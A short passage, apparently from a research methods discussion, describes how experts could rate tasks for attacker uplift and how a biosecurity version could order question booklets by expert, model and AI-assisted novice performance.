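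At the end, each expert rates how much every task would help an attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the flagged tasks are mostly hard ones with low ratings or easy ones with high ratings, the experts were probably judging danger rather than difficulty. The researchers could check this separately for each expert, because one might confuse the two even if the others don't.

A biosecurity version could use written questions, with experts' success rates providing the human-derived order. It should include a third booklet ordered by the results of novices who use AI models, since the comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this order may differ from the other two. The model-derived booklet would have to exclude physical laboratory tasks, and researchers would need a trial like Hong and colleagues' eight-week one to order those tasks at all.
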